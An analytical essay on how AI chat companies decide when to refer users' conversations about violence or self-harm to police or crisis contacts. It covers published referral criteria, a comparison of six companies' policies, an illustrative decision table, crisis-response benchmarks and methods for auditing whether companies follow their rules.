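In most places the law lets a company report the Friday message in case C, but it rarely settles how much less would be enough to allow a report, so the company's own policy has to. A rule is testable if two people who apply it to the same conversation get the same result, and if an outsider can check afterwards that they applied it correctly. A rule like "We may share information to protect safety" isn't testable because almost any decision would comply with it.

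### Five stages and eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues at two South Korean universities have made the most detailed attempt to set out when a company may justifiably report a private conversation to the police. They divide the process into five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral, and subsequent use by police, prosecutors and courts.

The researchers compare each stage with the original conversation rather than with the previous stage, because each step can look small. A company that already scans messages only has to let someone read one, and that reader only has to make a phone call, for a man who was complaining to a machine to become a suspect.

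They then set eight criteria, each of which is required, presumptive or recommended. A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. If a referral fails a presumptive one, the company can justify it only under a narrow exception that it published beforehand. Failing a recommended criterion doesn't rule out a referral, but it leaves the user with less protection.

| Criterion | Condition | Strength |
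|---|---|---|
| Severity | The conversation shows a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgment | The decision rests on facts in the conversation, a person reviews it first, and the company has published which kinds of fact decide | Required |
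| Recipient | Police hear only about risks to others, while self-harm goes to crisis or emergency services | Recommended |
| Minimisation | The company discloses what types of information it passes on, and sends only what prevention needs | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls the use of the conversation to punish the user for writing it | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | The company publishes its criteria and procedure in advance | Required |
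| | The company tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed | Recommended |

Whether a criterion is required or presumptive depends partly on three sets of American rules: HIPAA's exception for serious threats, the emergency exceptions in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three require a threat of serious harm, so severity is a required criterion. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive.

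Imminence is an exception to this pattern. All three sets of rules require it in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make it a presumptive requirement, because an absolute one would miss someone who describes concrete preparations for an attack but gives no date. They acknowledge that this is their own proposal, and they also add human review and the publication of decisive facts, which none of the three sets of rules requires. These choices are sensible, but a company could reject them without ignoring settled law.

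The narrow exception lets a company report someone whose target or date is unclear. There must be concrete evidence of means and preparations, and a human reviewer must have confirmed that the person intends to attack and could realistically do it. One of the researchers' examples is a user who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date or place. Case C falls just short because the user hasn't said what the gun is for. Someone who writes "I want to kill them" in anger, with no sign of means, timing or preparation, falls well short.

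Cheon and colleagues argue for the exception by citing Tumbler Ridge, where closing the shooter's account didn't prevent the attack. The exception probably wouldn't have covered her. Public accounts of the June 2025 conversations describe gun violence, and one complaint alleges "planning", but none mentions a weapon she had obtained or a place she had scouted. If the logs contain nothing more concrete, this framework would also have barred OpenAI from reporting her.

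The framework is too strict in making publication of the decisive facts a condition for justifying a report. None of the six companies in the study had published them, so on a literal reading none could have justified any report, even one about a user who named his victim and said he would kill her tonight. The victim would be left in danger because the company had failed to publish its rules. It makes more sense to treat publication as a separate duty, so that a regulator could penalise the company for breaching it but the company could still report the threat.

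The criterion on later use is for legislators. Cheon and colleagues borrow it from a US law that stops prosecutors from using patients' addiction treatment records against them without the patient's consent or a court order. Before the state punished someone for what they wrote to an AI, a judge would check whether the company's report had met the first four criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes in the normal way.

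### What six companies disclose

In October 2026 the researchers collected 27 public documents, including privacy policies, terms of service, safety notices and policies on government requests, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the maker of Grok. Three of the four authors independently answered eight questions about each company. The questions left out the criterion on later use, because it binds the state, and split the criterion on notice in two. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 answers, or 85%, and the majority decided the rest.

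| Company | Risks it may report | Must the harm be imminent? | Does it commit to a human decision? | Information it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Violence against others | Yes | Yes | Personal data, including use of the service |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against itself, its staff or its customers | No | No | "Limited information", which can include content |
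| Meta | A list of situations that runs from emergencies to fraud | No | No | Unspecified |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | No | Inputs, outputs and actions, among other things |
| xAI | Risks to personal safety, rights or property | No | No | Inputs and outputs |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No | No | "Personal information" |

Google and xAI describe recipients only as people outside the company and don't name the police. None of the six requires an identifiable target, and none promises to tell users after reporting them. But all except xAI promise to tell users when a government asks for their data, and Google and Meta do so even after an emergency, once secrecy is no longer needed. They could make the same promise about their own reports.

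OpenAI's row depends on which of its documents takes priority. Its April 2026 safety notice limits referrals to imminent and credible risks to others. Its privacy policy, updated in September, lets it share data with governments to protect its rights and property, among other purposes. The evaluators first treated such broad clauses as defining what a company may report. They later adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals overrides a general one, and rejudged seven answers. Without that rule, no company in the study would count as limiting reports to imminent danger or to physical harm. The researchers are open about this. OpenAI's users face the same problem, because they can't tell which document the company follows.

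The 85% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks. The evaluators were unanimous on all 30 answers to five of the questions, including whether the company notifies users afterwards, which had the same answer for all six companies. On severity, minimisation and advance notice, they were unanimous in only 11 of 18 cases (61%). They had also helped to design the criteria and worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are right. Agreement among evaluators who had no part in the study would be a better test.

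The study covers only American companies and only the documents they publish. A company's staff may follow stricter or looser rules in private. Some of the documents cover a company's whole range of products, so Microsoft's statement about limited information, for example, may not apply to conversations with Copilot, its assistant.

### A decision table

This policy is an invented example. No company uses it, and Cheon and colleagues didn't propose it. Its rules on police reports draw on their criteria, but the time limits and everything about replies, memory, storage and alerts are additions.

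A decision table lists facts about a conversation (the inputs) and gives the action for each combination (the outputs). This one has six inputs.

| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Severity | No serious physical harm in view; possible; stated or under way |
| Target | The user, by their own act; the user, by someone else's act; another identifiable person, place or group; other people in general |
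| Imminence | Now; within seven days; later, or no time given |
| Means | None mentioned; within reach; active preparation, such as scouting a place |
| Confidence in identity | Match, mismatch or no data, when software compares the user's claims with billing and location records |
| Age | Adult; under 18 |

Software first estimates each value, and a reviewer corrects it before anything leaves the company. Even age is partly an estimate, and OpenAI's can override the birthdate a user gave, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026).

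The first four inputs determine which rule applies. The software starts at the top of the next table and stops at the first row that fits.

| What the conversation shows | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to the user is happening now | Gives the emergency number first and sends the case to a reviewer at once. Calls for help if the user agrees or stops replying, and after an overdose even if the user refuses |
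| The user may seriously harm themselves | Gives a crisis line, keeps talking and reviews within an hour. Alerts a chosen contact, or a parent if the user is under 18, if the reviewer is seriously concerned |
| Someone else may seriously harm the user | Gives a suitable helpline. Tells nobody unless the user asks |
| The user states an intention to seriously harm an identifiable target now or within seven days | Sends the case to a reviewer at once. Tells the police if the threat is credible |
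| The user has the means and states an intention to attack, or is actively preparing, even if the target or date is missing | Sends the case to two reviewers. Tells the police if both confirm the intention and a realistic possibility of an attack |
| The user may seriously harm someone, but the evidence is weaker | Reviews related conversations the same day and checks again after a few days. Tells nobody |
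| Anything else | Treats the conversation normally |

Four inputs with 3, 4, 3 and 3 possible values make 108 combinations. A program can run all of them and list which row each one reaches. Staff should read with particular care the combinations that reach the last row, because any dangerous combination that nobody thought of will be there.

Software that applies only the first row that fits can miss a risk to someone else. Suppose a user writes that he will kill his family and then himself. The software would stop at the self-harm row, which comes first, and alert his chosen contact, but tell nobody about the threat to his family. Cheon and colleagues avoid this by assessing the risk to others separately from the risk to the user. The software should likewise go through the table once for each person at risk.

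### The three cases, and one changed fact in each

In all three cases the severity is "possible", the user is an adult, and the company has no data to confirm who they are. The results are very different because the other inputs differ.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The user, by her partner's act | The user, by his own act | A named colleague |
| Imminence | No time given | Within seven days | No time given |
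| Means | None mentioned | Within reach | Within reach |
| Reply | Asks whether she is safe and who can see the phone; gives a helpline | Asks whether he has taken any pills; gives a crisis line and keeps talking | Asks what he wants the gun for; gives no information about the colleague |
| Memory rule | Keeps nothing about the flat, the refuge or the partner | Keeps a short safety record without his name or street | Keeps a short safety record without the colleague's name |
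| Retention period | Normal | Pauses deletion during the review, then normal | Pauses deletion until the second check, then normal |
| Reviewer | None | One, within an hour | One, the same day |
| Recipient | Nobody | His chosen contact, if the reviewer is seriously concerned | Nobody |
| Data sent | None | A general reason, with no chat text | None |
| Notice to the user | None | A warning before the alert, with the contact's name | None |

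One fact now changes in each case. In case A, the woman writes that her partner is at the door. In case B, the user is 16. In case C, the user writes that he bought the gun "for him", meaning the colleague, but still gives no date. The next table lists only the outputs that change.

| | Case A: he is at the door | Case B: the user is 16 | Case C: the gun is "for him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input that changes | Imminence, to "now" | Age, to "under 18" | Severity, to "stated" |
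| Reply | Gives the emergency number first and offers to call | | Urges him to leave the gun with someone else and to call a crisis line |
| Retention period | Pauses deletion during the review | | If the company reports him, keeps both sides of the conversation until the case ends |
| Reviewer | One, at once | | Two, at once |
| Recipient | Police, if she agrees or stops replying | A linked parent, or another adult he has named if the parent seems dangerous | Police, if both reviewers confirm the danger |
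| Data sent | Her address, the danger, and a request not to ring her phone | | The threat, the messages around it, any sign that he was joking, his account details and the colleague's name |
| Notice to the user | Asks before calling, but writes nothing more on the screen once she stops replying | A warning before the alert, with the adult's name, unless naming that adult would put him in danger | After the danger has passed |

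The woman's silence is harder to interpret than silence after an overdose. She may be hiding, or she may have fled and left the phone behind. The policy treats both kinds of silence as a reason to call because her life may be in danger either way. But a ringing phone could reveal where she is, so the reviewer has to warn the dispatcher.

In case B, mistaking a teenager for an adult does more harm than the reverse. If the software classifies a 16-year-old as an adult, it may be that no one hears about him. A 30-year-old mistaken for a teenager probably has no linked parent to alert, and the reviewer can still turn to his chosen contact.

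The imminence test would also be wrong for some alerts to parents. NBC Palm Springs reports that in August OpenAI planned to add alerts about eating disorders, which can cause harm over months. A company that wanted such alerts would need a separate row for them with no time limit.

Adding two words changes the response to case C from a private check to a possible police report. That is uncomfortable, but the words express an intention to attack, which was missing before, and two people must be convinced that he means it before the company reports him. If the account is new and its location doesn't match the user's claims, the company should still report a credible threat, but it should tell the police that the user may be impersonating someone else.

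### Fixed rules or reviewers' judgment

Applying a table like this still takes judgment, because somebody has to decide whether "for him" was a threat or a sick joke. The psychologists who rated simulated conversations for Areias and colleagues often disagreed about threats to others, and reviewers will too. But with a table they disagree about one particular fact, such as whether the user has stated an intention, which a supervisor can look at. If they had to decide whether a risk was "imminent and credible", they might disagree without knowing why.

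Fixed rules also make it harder to treat important people differently, because a threat to the company's chief executive has to meet the same conditions as a threat to a stranger. A manager could still overrule the investigators, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege OpenAI's leaders did, but would have to record which fact they disputed.

With any fixed line, some cases fall just on the wrong side. A user with no weapon who threatens to harm a named person in eight days would get a quieter review than one who says six. OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible to catch cases that a strict list of conditions would miss. Reviewers can also cheat by choosing the outcome first and then filling in the inputs to match.

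Reviewers should therefore be free to depart from the table in either direction, provided a colleague agrees and they write down what the table missed. If someone could die while a reviewer looks for a colleague, the reviewer should act first and get the second opinion afterwards. When the same departure recurs, the company should change the table. Clinicians already use structured guides for assessing the risk of violence in much the same way.

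Automatic measures need clear rules even more, because no reviewer is there to interpret a vague one. OpenAI's planned pauses for users who fixate on violence may come "after multiple such chats", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). "Multiple" could mean two chats in a year or ten in a day. A testable rule would specify a number of chats and a time period, and define fixation clearly enough that a crime novelist could predict whether a pause would apply to her.

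### Would publishing the thresholds help attackers?

Cheon and colleagues want companies to publish the facts that decide a referral and the conditions for any exception, but not their detection algorithms. The usual objection to publishing thresholds is that attackers would learn what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues offer no evidence on evasion, so their case rests on reasoning.

A careful attacker gains little from the published version of the policy. He can guess that naming a victim and a date is unwise, and OpenAI has already announced that it may report people who do neither. If he leaves out his target and weapon, the assistant also becomes less useful to him. Hiding the seven-day limit would protect almost nobody, since omitting the date is easier than picking one eight days away. Many people who write threats in a rage also won't have looked up the policy first.

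Swatting is a better reason for caution. A published threshold would show someone who wants to send armed police to an enemy's house exactly what to type while posing as that person. The company should therefore publish what counts as a danger but keep its identity checks secret. It should also withhold the wording and scores that trigger a flag, because an attacker could use them to rephrase a message until it got through.

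Publishing the rules might also affect people who need help. Cheon and colleagues argue that users who can't tell what leads to a referral may say less. They cite research on government surveillance, including a finding that views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. But that research concerns people who learned they might be watched, and it doesn't show that they would have read more freely if the government had published precise rules. A clear statement that the company doesn't report suicidal users to the police might reassure the man in case B, while a list of what leads to a referral that includes "means within reach" might lead him not to mention the pills. Companies could test different wordings with people who have been suicidal before choosing one.

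Examples may be easier to understand than definitions. Rijo notes that OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is to include anonymised examples of how violence-related harm appears in conversations. If OpenAI also published its decision in each case and which facts determined the decision, readers could work out roughly where its threshold lies. The examples should include some cases that OpenAI dismissed.

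### Making the documents agree

A company can have good reason to use different tests in different documents. OpenAI's separate test for emergency requests from governments is reasonable because a police request is a different situation from a report the company starts itself. There is no similar reason for its safety notice and privacy policy to conflict.

Anthropic's documents conflict too. Its privacy policy sets conditions for reporting a user, but its consumer terms reserve the right to do so "at our sole discretion". A user who read both couldn't tell whether the conditions limit that discretion.

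Cheon and colleagues propose a simple fix in which the company adds an exception to its broad clause, stating that "proactive referral of conversations follows the criteria of the safety notice". This would help OpenAI's users immediately, although the notice doesn't list the "structured criteria" that staff use in serious cases. Anthropic would first have to publish a notice for its terms to refer to.

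A more durable solution is to put the rules in a single dated document. The privacy policy, the terms and the help pages would link to it instead of restating it, so nobody could update one and forget the others. OpenAI, for example, didn't add its flexible criteria to the privacy policy it updated in September. A company should also keep old versions online, so someone it reported in June can read the rules that applied in June.

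The document needs a section for each legal system. None of the 27 documents that Cheon and colleagues analysed gives different referral criteria for different countries, even though a company may have to report a threat in the EU that it could lawfully leave unreported in the United States.

Companies may resist being this specific because a clear promise is easier to sue over than a vague one. That is another reason for lawmakers to protect companies that follow their published rules in good faith.

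The assistant should work from the same document. If the man in case B asks who will find out about the pills, the assistant's answer should match the rule the reviewer will apply an hour later.

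## How to check that the policy is followed

An outsider can check what the assistant tells the man in case B by typing his messages and reading the answer. It is much harder to check whether a reviewer follows the same policy an hour later, because everything after the reply happens inside the company. Cheon and colleagues compared what six companies promise in their documents, but documents can't show whether a company keeps its promises.

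### Who can check which step

| Step | What an outsider can test | What takes access to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The questions it asks and the services it names | The instructions and safety notes the model received |
| Memory | Whether a planted detail comes back | Whether the detail is still in storage |
| Storage | What the company returns when users ask for their data | Logs, backups and deletion records |
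| Flagging | Visible effects only, such as a crisis banner or a ban | Scores, cut-offs and the conversations the software passed over |
| Human review | Almost nothing | Who read what, how quickly, and why they decided as they did |
| Alerts and police reports | Whether a test contact gets a notice | What the company sent, to whom and when |

Companies have begun to let some outsiders evaluate their systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. They will have a secure place to work on site and rules on conflicts of interest. A similar arrangement could cover crisis reviews, but it would also need clinicians, because these four organisations study AI systems.

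If assessors need a company's invitation, the company can decline to invite them or keep them away from its worst cases. A regulator with the right powers can demand the records anyway, require every company to count in the same way, and compare a company's account of a referral with the police file.

### Clinician-scored tests of replies

Researchers have tested the assistant's reply far more than any later step. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) found that several models were generally reliable when a user disclosed a crisis outright but handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. The models also relied heavily on stock phrases. For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees assessed one open model, OLMo-2-32b. The more signs of suicide risk the user gave, the less likely the model was to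 invite them to keep talking, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

Two larger benchmarks followed in autumn 2026. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, used 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation has its own list of things a good reply should do, and each item has a weight from 1 to 20. A model's score for one conversation is:

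score = total weight of the items the reply satisfied ÷ total weight of all items

Suppose the list for case B gave 20 points for asking whether he has taken any pills, 15 for naming a crisis line and 5 for inviting him to keep talking. A reply that asked about pills and invited him to keep talking, but didn't name a crisis line, would score 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. Only the final reply counts, so a model gets no credit for a phone number it gave two messages earlier.

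Three language models grade by majority vote whether a reply satisfied each item. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another. The median score among the 25 models tested was 71.4%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
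| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

When a model fully recognised a crisis, it still missed at least one recommended resource or safety step 35.3% of the time. This is less serious than it sounds, because 94.5% of the 200 such conversations checked included some route to human help, though often a generic one. Replies also didn't improve as the user moved from thinking about self-harm to acting on it, when improvement would matter most.

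The scoring favours long answers. Muse Spark's typical reply ran to 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because a safety plan needs some length, but someone considering an overdose may not read such a long reply.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of crisis, including domestic violence. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, using a language model to play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52 to 96 out of 100. Models nearly always made sound clinical judgements, and differed most in whether they asked the questions needed to understand the danger. Domestic violence had the lowest average score of the four risk areas, at 88.9. Telling a model to act as a therapist improved its handling of risk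 in 24 comparisons and worsened it in 37, so a company can't assume that a well-meant instruction helps.

The simulated patients may be too easy a test. The researchers showed that the patients' language resembled that of real users, but no one in the real conversations used for comparison was at risk.

A company could cite K-Bench to show that the best models are close to perfect, or DistressBench to show that a typical model misses more than a quarter of what clinicians wanted. Both can be right, because DistressBench checks for specific actions in each scenario. Auditors therefore have to choose their scoring rules before anyone sees the results.

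Vowels and colleagues also tested models through the developers' interface, without the memory, moderation or human escalation that a consumer app may add. The 2026 audits of harmful chatbot output, such as *Online Harms AI Audit* by Steel, Owen and Bridgman, do not measure how companies handle users' data.

### Matched pairs

To test the rest of the process, a tester starts with the live app. The tester writes a crisis conversation, records what the policy requires, and writes a second version that differs in one fact. In case C, the second version might add that the gun is "for him". The tester sends each version many times, from separate accounts and in random order, because the same message can get different replies.

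An auditor tests whether changing a detail about the user changes the outcome only when it should. If a 16-year-old and a 30-year-old write the same message about pills, a parent linked to the 16-year-old's account should hear about it. If two users differ only in that one's name or dialect suggests a particular ethnic group, the outcome should be the same for both. The auditor counts both missed changes and unwarranted ones, because a system that reacts to every difference would pass the first test and fail the second.

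The best-known outside test of parental alerts, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, varied age and parental linking together. Before the teen version launched, some test accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds linked to a parent and others to unlinked 17-year-olds, so any difference between those groups could come from age or from linking. The test still shows that parents didn't get alerts for new accounts.

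Even that answer has a margin of error. If a tester sees no alerts in *n* independent attempts, the highest true alert rate that fits the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 12 accounts that produced no alerts, this comes to about 22%. A parent couldn't rely on a system that worked a fifth of the time, so the criticism is still valid, but a company could fairly object to a headline saying the system never works. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did get alerts on older accounts, so future tests should also compare new accounts with old ones.

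### A planted address

To test memory, the tester invents an address and includes it in a crisis conversation. Jarin and colleagues used invented details in much the same way. For case A, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a plausible street name that doesn't exist in the town, so that nobody lives at the address.
2. Type it once, in a conversation about leaving a violent partner, and don't ask the assistant to remember it.
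3. Over the next few weeks, ask for ordinary help, such as a restaurant nearby or a letter to a bank, and search every reply for the street.
4. Ask directly what the assistant knows about where the user lives.
5. Delete the conversation, then repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Ask the same questions from an account that never received the address. If the street appears there too, the model is guessing.

Under the policy in the previous section, the assistant should keep nothing about the flat, so even one appearance is a failure. If the flat never appears, that suggests the assistant didn't keep it in memory, but the address could still be in the company's log.

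In Europe or the UK, a tester can sometimes check what a company keeps in its logs by requesting their personal data. The tester asks for a copy, deletes the chat, and asks again after the stated retention period has passed. On Claude, that period is much longer for chats flagged as breaking the rules. If the deleted chat was not flagged but still appears in the second copy, the company has broken its own retention schedule, unless a legal exception applies.

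A response that reports no stored details proves less, since the company writes it and might not have searched its backups. An auditor inside the company can search storage directly for the planted street name. The street is invented, so finding it exposes nobody.

### Re-reading past cases

Only someone with access to real cases can judge whether reviewers made the right decisions. The auditor draws a random sample of flagged conversations and gives each to two independent readers. The readers see only what the company's reviewer saw before deciding, so that neither the decision nor later events influence them. They apply the company's published rule, and a third person settles disagreements.

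Suppose a service handles one million conversations in a month. Its software flags 1,000 of them, and its reviewers report 20 to the police. Auditors re-read all 1,000 and conclude that 40 met the conditions for a report, including 15 of the 20 reported. The 20 reports contain 160 items of personal data, such as a name, an address or a message, and the rule doesn't justify sending 40 of them.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
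|---|---|---|
| Share of real dangers caught | Justified reports ÷ all conversations that met the rule | At most 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5% |
| Share of reports that were justified | Justified reports ÷ all reports | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Time to review | Time of decision − time of flag | Median 40 minutes; slowest tenth over 9 hours |
| Excess data sent | Items the rule didn't justify ÷ all items sent | 40 ÷ 160 = 25% |
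| Agreement between the two readers | κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ) | 0.74 |

The median review time looks reassuring, but the man in case B could be among the slowest tenth of reviews. Auditors should also record what a report left out, because a company could score zero for excess data by withholding the messages that show a user was joking.

The last measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of conversations on which the two readers agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader would have reported 40 of the 1,000 conversations, and they agreed on 980. That is 98% agreement, but two people who each picked 40 at random would agree on about 92%, because both would leave most conversations unreported. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance,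 so the result here, 0.74, is fairly good.

A very low kappa can be a reason to drop a question from the review. When Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to label each message in a conversation, agreement was barely better than chance (a version of kappa for several raters was about 0.03), so the researchers dropped the labels. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave suicide risk the same severity level only 65.7% of the time. An auditor should therefore expect readers to disagree about how urgent a case was, and be slow to blame a reviewer for choosing a neighbouring level.

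### The cases nobody flagged

The first result in the table includes "at most" because the auditors haven't looked at the other 999,000 conversations. Missed dangers are the hardest cases to count because the conversations usually look like any others until someone gets hurt, and often afterwards too. Wrong reports are easier to count because they produce an angry user and a police record.

Auditors can estimate how many unflagged conversations met the rule by reading a random sample. If they read 10,000 and find one, that suggests about 100 in the whole month, which would lower the estimated share of dangers caught from 37.5% to 11%. But a single find is weak evidence. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 560, so the company might be catching 35% of dangers or less than 3%.

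The method works only for common dangers. In the earlier example of a service with a billion users, the software missed ten people who were planning attacks. An auditor would have to read the chats of about 100 million users to expect to find one of them. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning and the same software caught 90% of them, it would miss 150,000 people. A sample of 100,000 users would include about 15 of them.

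Finding those 15 cases would be a serious invasion of privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of 100,000 people whom nobody suspected of anything, for a purpose none of those people had in mind. Asking for volunteers wouldn't solve this, because people with something to hide would tend to refuse. And a reader who found someone in danger could hardly ignore it, so the audit would become another way of searching for people in danger.

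An auditor can reduce the cost by reading more of the conversations that only just escaped a flag and very few of those with low scores. The estimate then adds up the results for each band of scores:

estimated missed cases = sum over bands of (conversations in the band × dangerous ones found ÷ conversations read)

Software can remove names and addresses before anyone reads the text, and readers can work on the company's premises without copying anything. Some people still need to read the low-scoring bands, because the software makes its worst mistakes there.

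For planned attacks, a better method is to plant test cases, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An AI company could insert invented conversations into its system and count how many reach a reviewer. This exposes no real user, but it covers only the dangers the test writers thought of. After an attack, police could add a real example by asking whether the attacker had an account and what the company had done about it. Such cases are too few and too unusual to calculate a rate from, but they can reveal kinds of failure nobody had tested for.

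### What a report on referrals should count

| Subject | What the company should publish |
|---|---|
| Flags | Conversations and users flagged, by type of danger and language |
| Reviews | How many a person read and dismissed, with the median time and the slowest tenth |
| Reports | Police reports by country, type of target and rule used; threats against the company itself; alerts to relatives and contacts |
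| Outcomes | What responders found: a danger, no danger, the wrong person or no information; any arrests, charges or injuries |
| Errors | Unjustified reports, estimated missed cases, excess data and mistaken identities |
| Appeals | How many users appealed, how many succeeded and how long they waited |

The company would depend on the police to learn the outcomes, and many forces won't reply, so "no information" needs its own line. Outcomes are also a poor test of the decision. A justified report may end with no charges because the visit calmed someone down, and police may arrest a user over a report that should never have been made. According to Rijo, OpenAI supports its statement that referrals are disrupting violent plots with links to two news stories. One concerns the Brazilian man who denies guilt and who spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His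 arrest shows that the police acted on the referral, but not whether they were right to do so.

As of 5 December 2026, no company is known to publish figures on all these subjects. OpenAI comes closest with its total of more than 200 police referrals for July to September, but Bot Mutiny notes that the announcement didn't include figures for an earlier quarter or the number of accounts banned or paused. OpenAI has promised "relevant data" in its first Community Safety Report but hasn't committed to particular counts. Anthropic's transparency pages cover bans, appeals and government requests, but most public information about its reports to San Francisco police comes from the police's own records.

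Companies can count the reports they make on their own initiative, as they already do for child abuse material. OpenAI lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. In its notes for the first half of 2025, it explains that one user or image can lead to several reports and that the total includes follow-ups. A company that publishes referral figures should therefore count people and referrals separately, because 200 referrals could involve 200 dangerous people, or far fewer people and many follow-up messages.

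European law already makes companies publish some of this information. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, which the Digital Services Act requires, has sections on users' means of redress and on automated tools. Regulators could add the number of police referrals to the same form. For small countries, they should let companies combine figures, because an entry such as "one report, one arrest" could identify the person.

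### Sending test crises to live services

Each test a company passes creates work for its staff, because a reviewer has to read the fake suicidal message that the software detected. Someone in real danger may be waiting in the meantime. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts in its assessment. Many of them didn't describe a crisis, but a few hundred convincing fake crises in a single night could overwhelm a small team.

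Reviewers haven't agreed to take part either, and reading about an overdose is distressing whether or not it happened. Rein and colleagues warned people about the subject before they wrote or checked conversations, and let them refuse tasks without penalty. A company can't let reviewers refuse individual tests without revealing which cases are fake. But it can tell them when they start the job that some cases will be fake, and tell them soon after each decision whether the case was real.

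Threats are the most dangerous thing to test because a convincing version of case C could lead police to send armed officers to a stranger's home. Under a law like Florida's, the tester might also be committing a crime, since a researcher who hopes a reviewer will read the message can't claim it was private. Nobody should send test threats to a live service without the company's agreement. Auditors can instead run them through a copy of the system that can't contact the police.

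Testers can use the live app for tests about self-harm if they take precautions. They should act as the parent or trusted contact themselves, use no real person's name or address, send only a few messages an hour, and stop before the company might call an ambulance. They should never phone a crisis line as part of the test, because that takes a counsellor away from a caller.

Telling the company in advance makes a test safer but less realistic, because the company might treat the test accounts with special care. An independent body could hold a sealed list of the accounts instead. The company's software would check an account against the list only when a reviewer was about to contact someone outside the company, and would block the message if the account was listed, so that police weren't sent to a fake address. Reviewers would still handle the case like any other.
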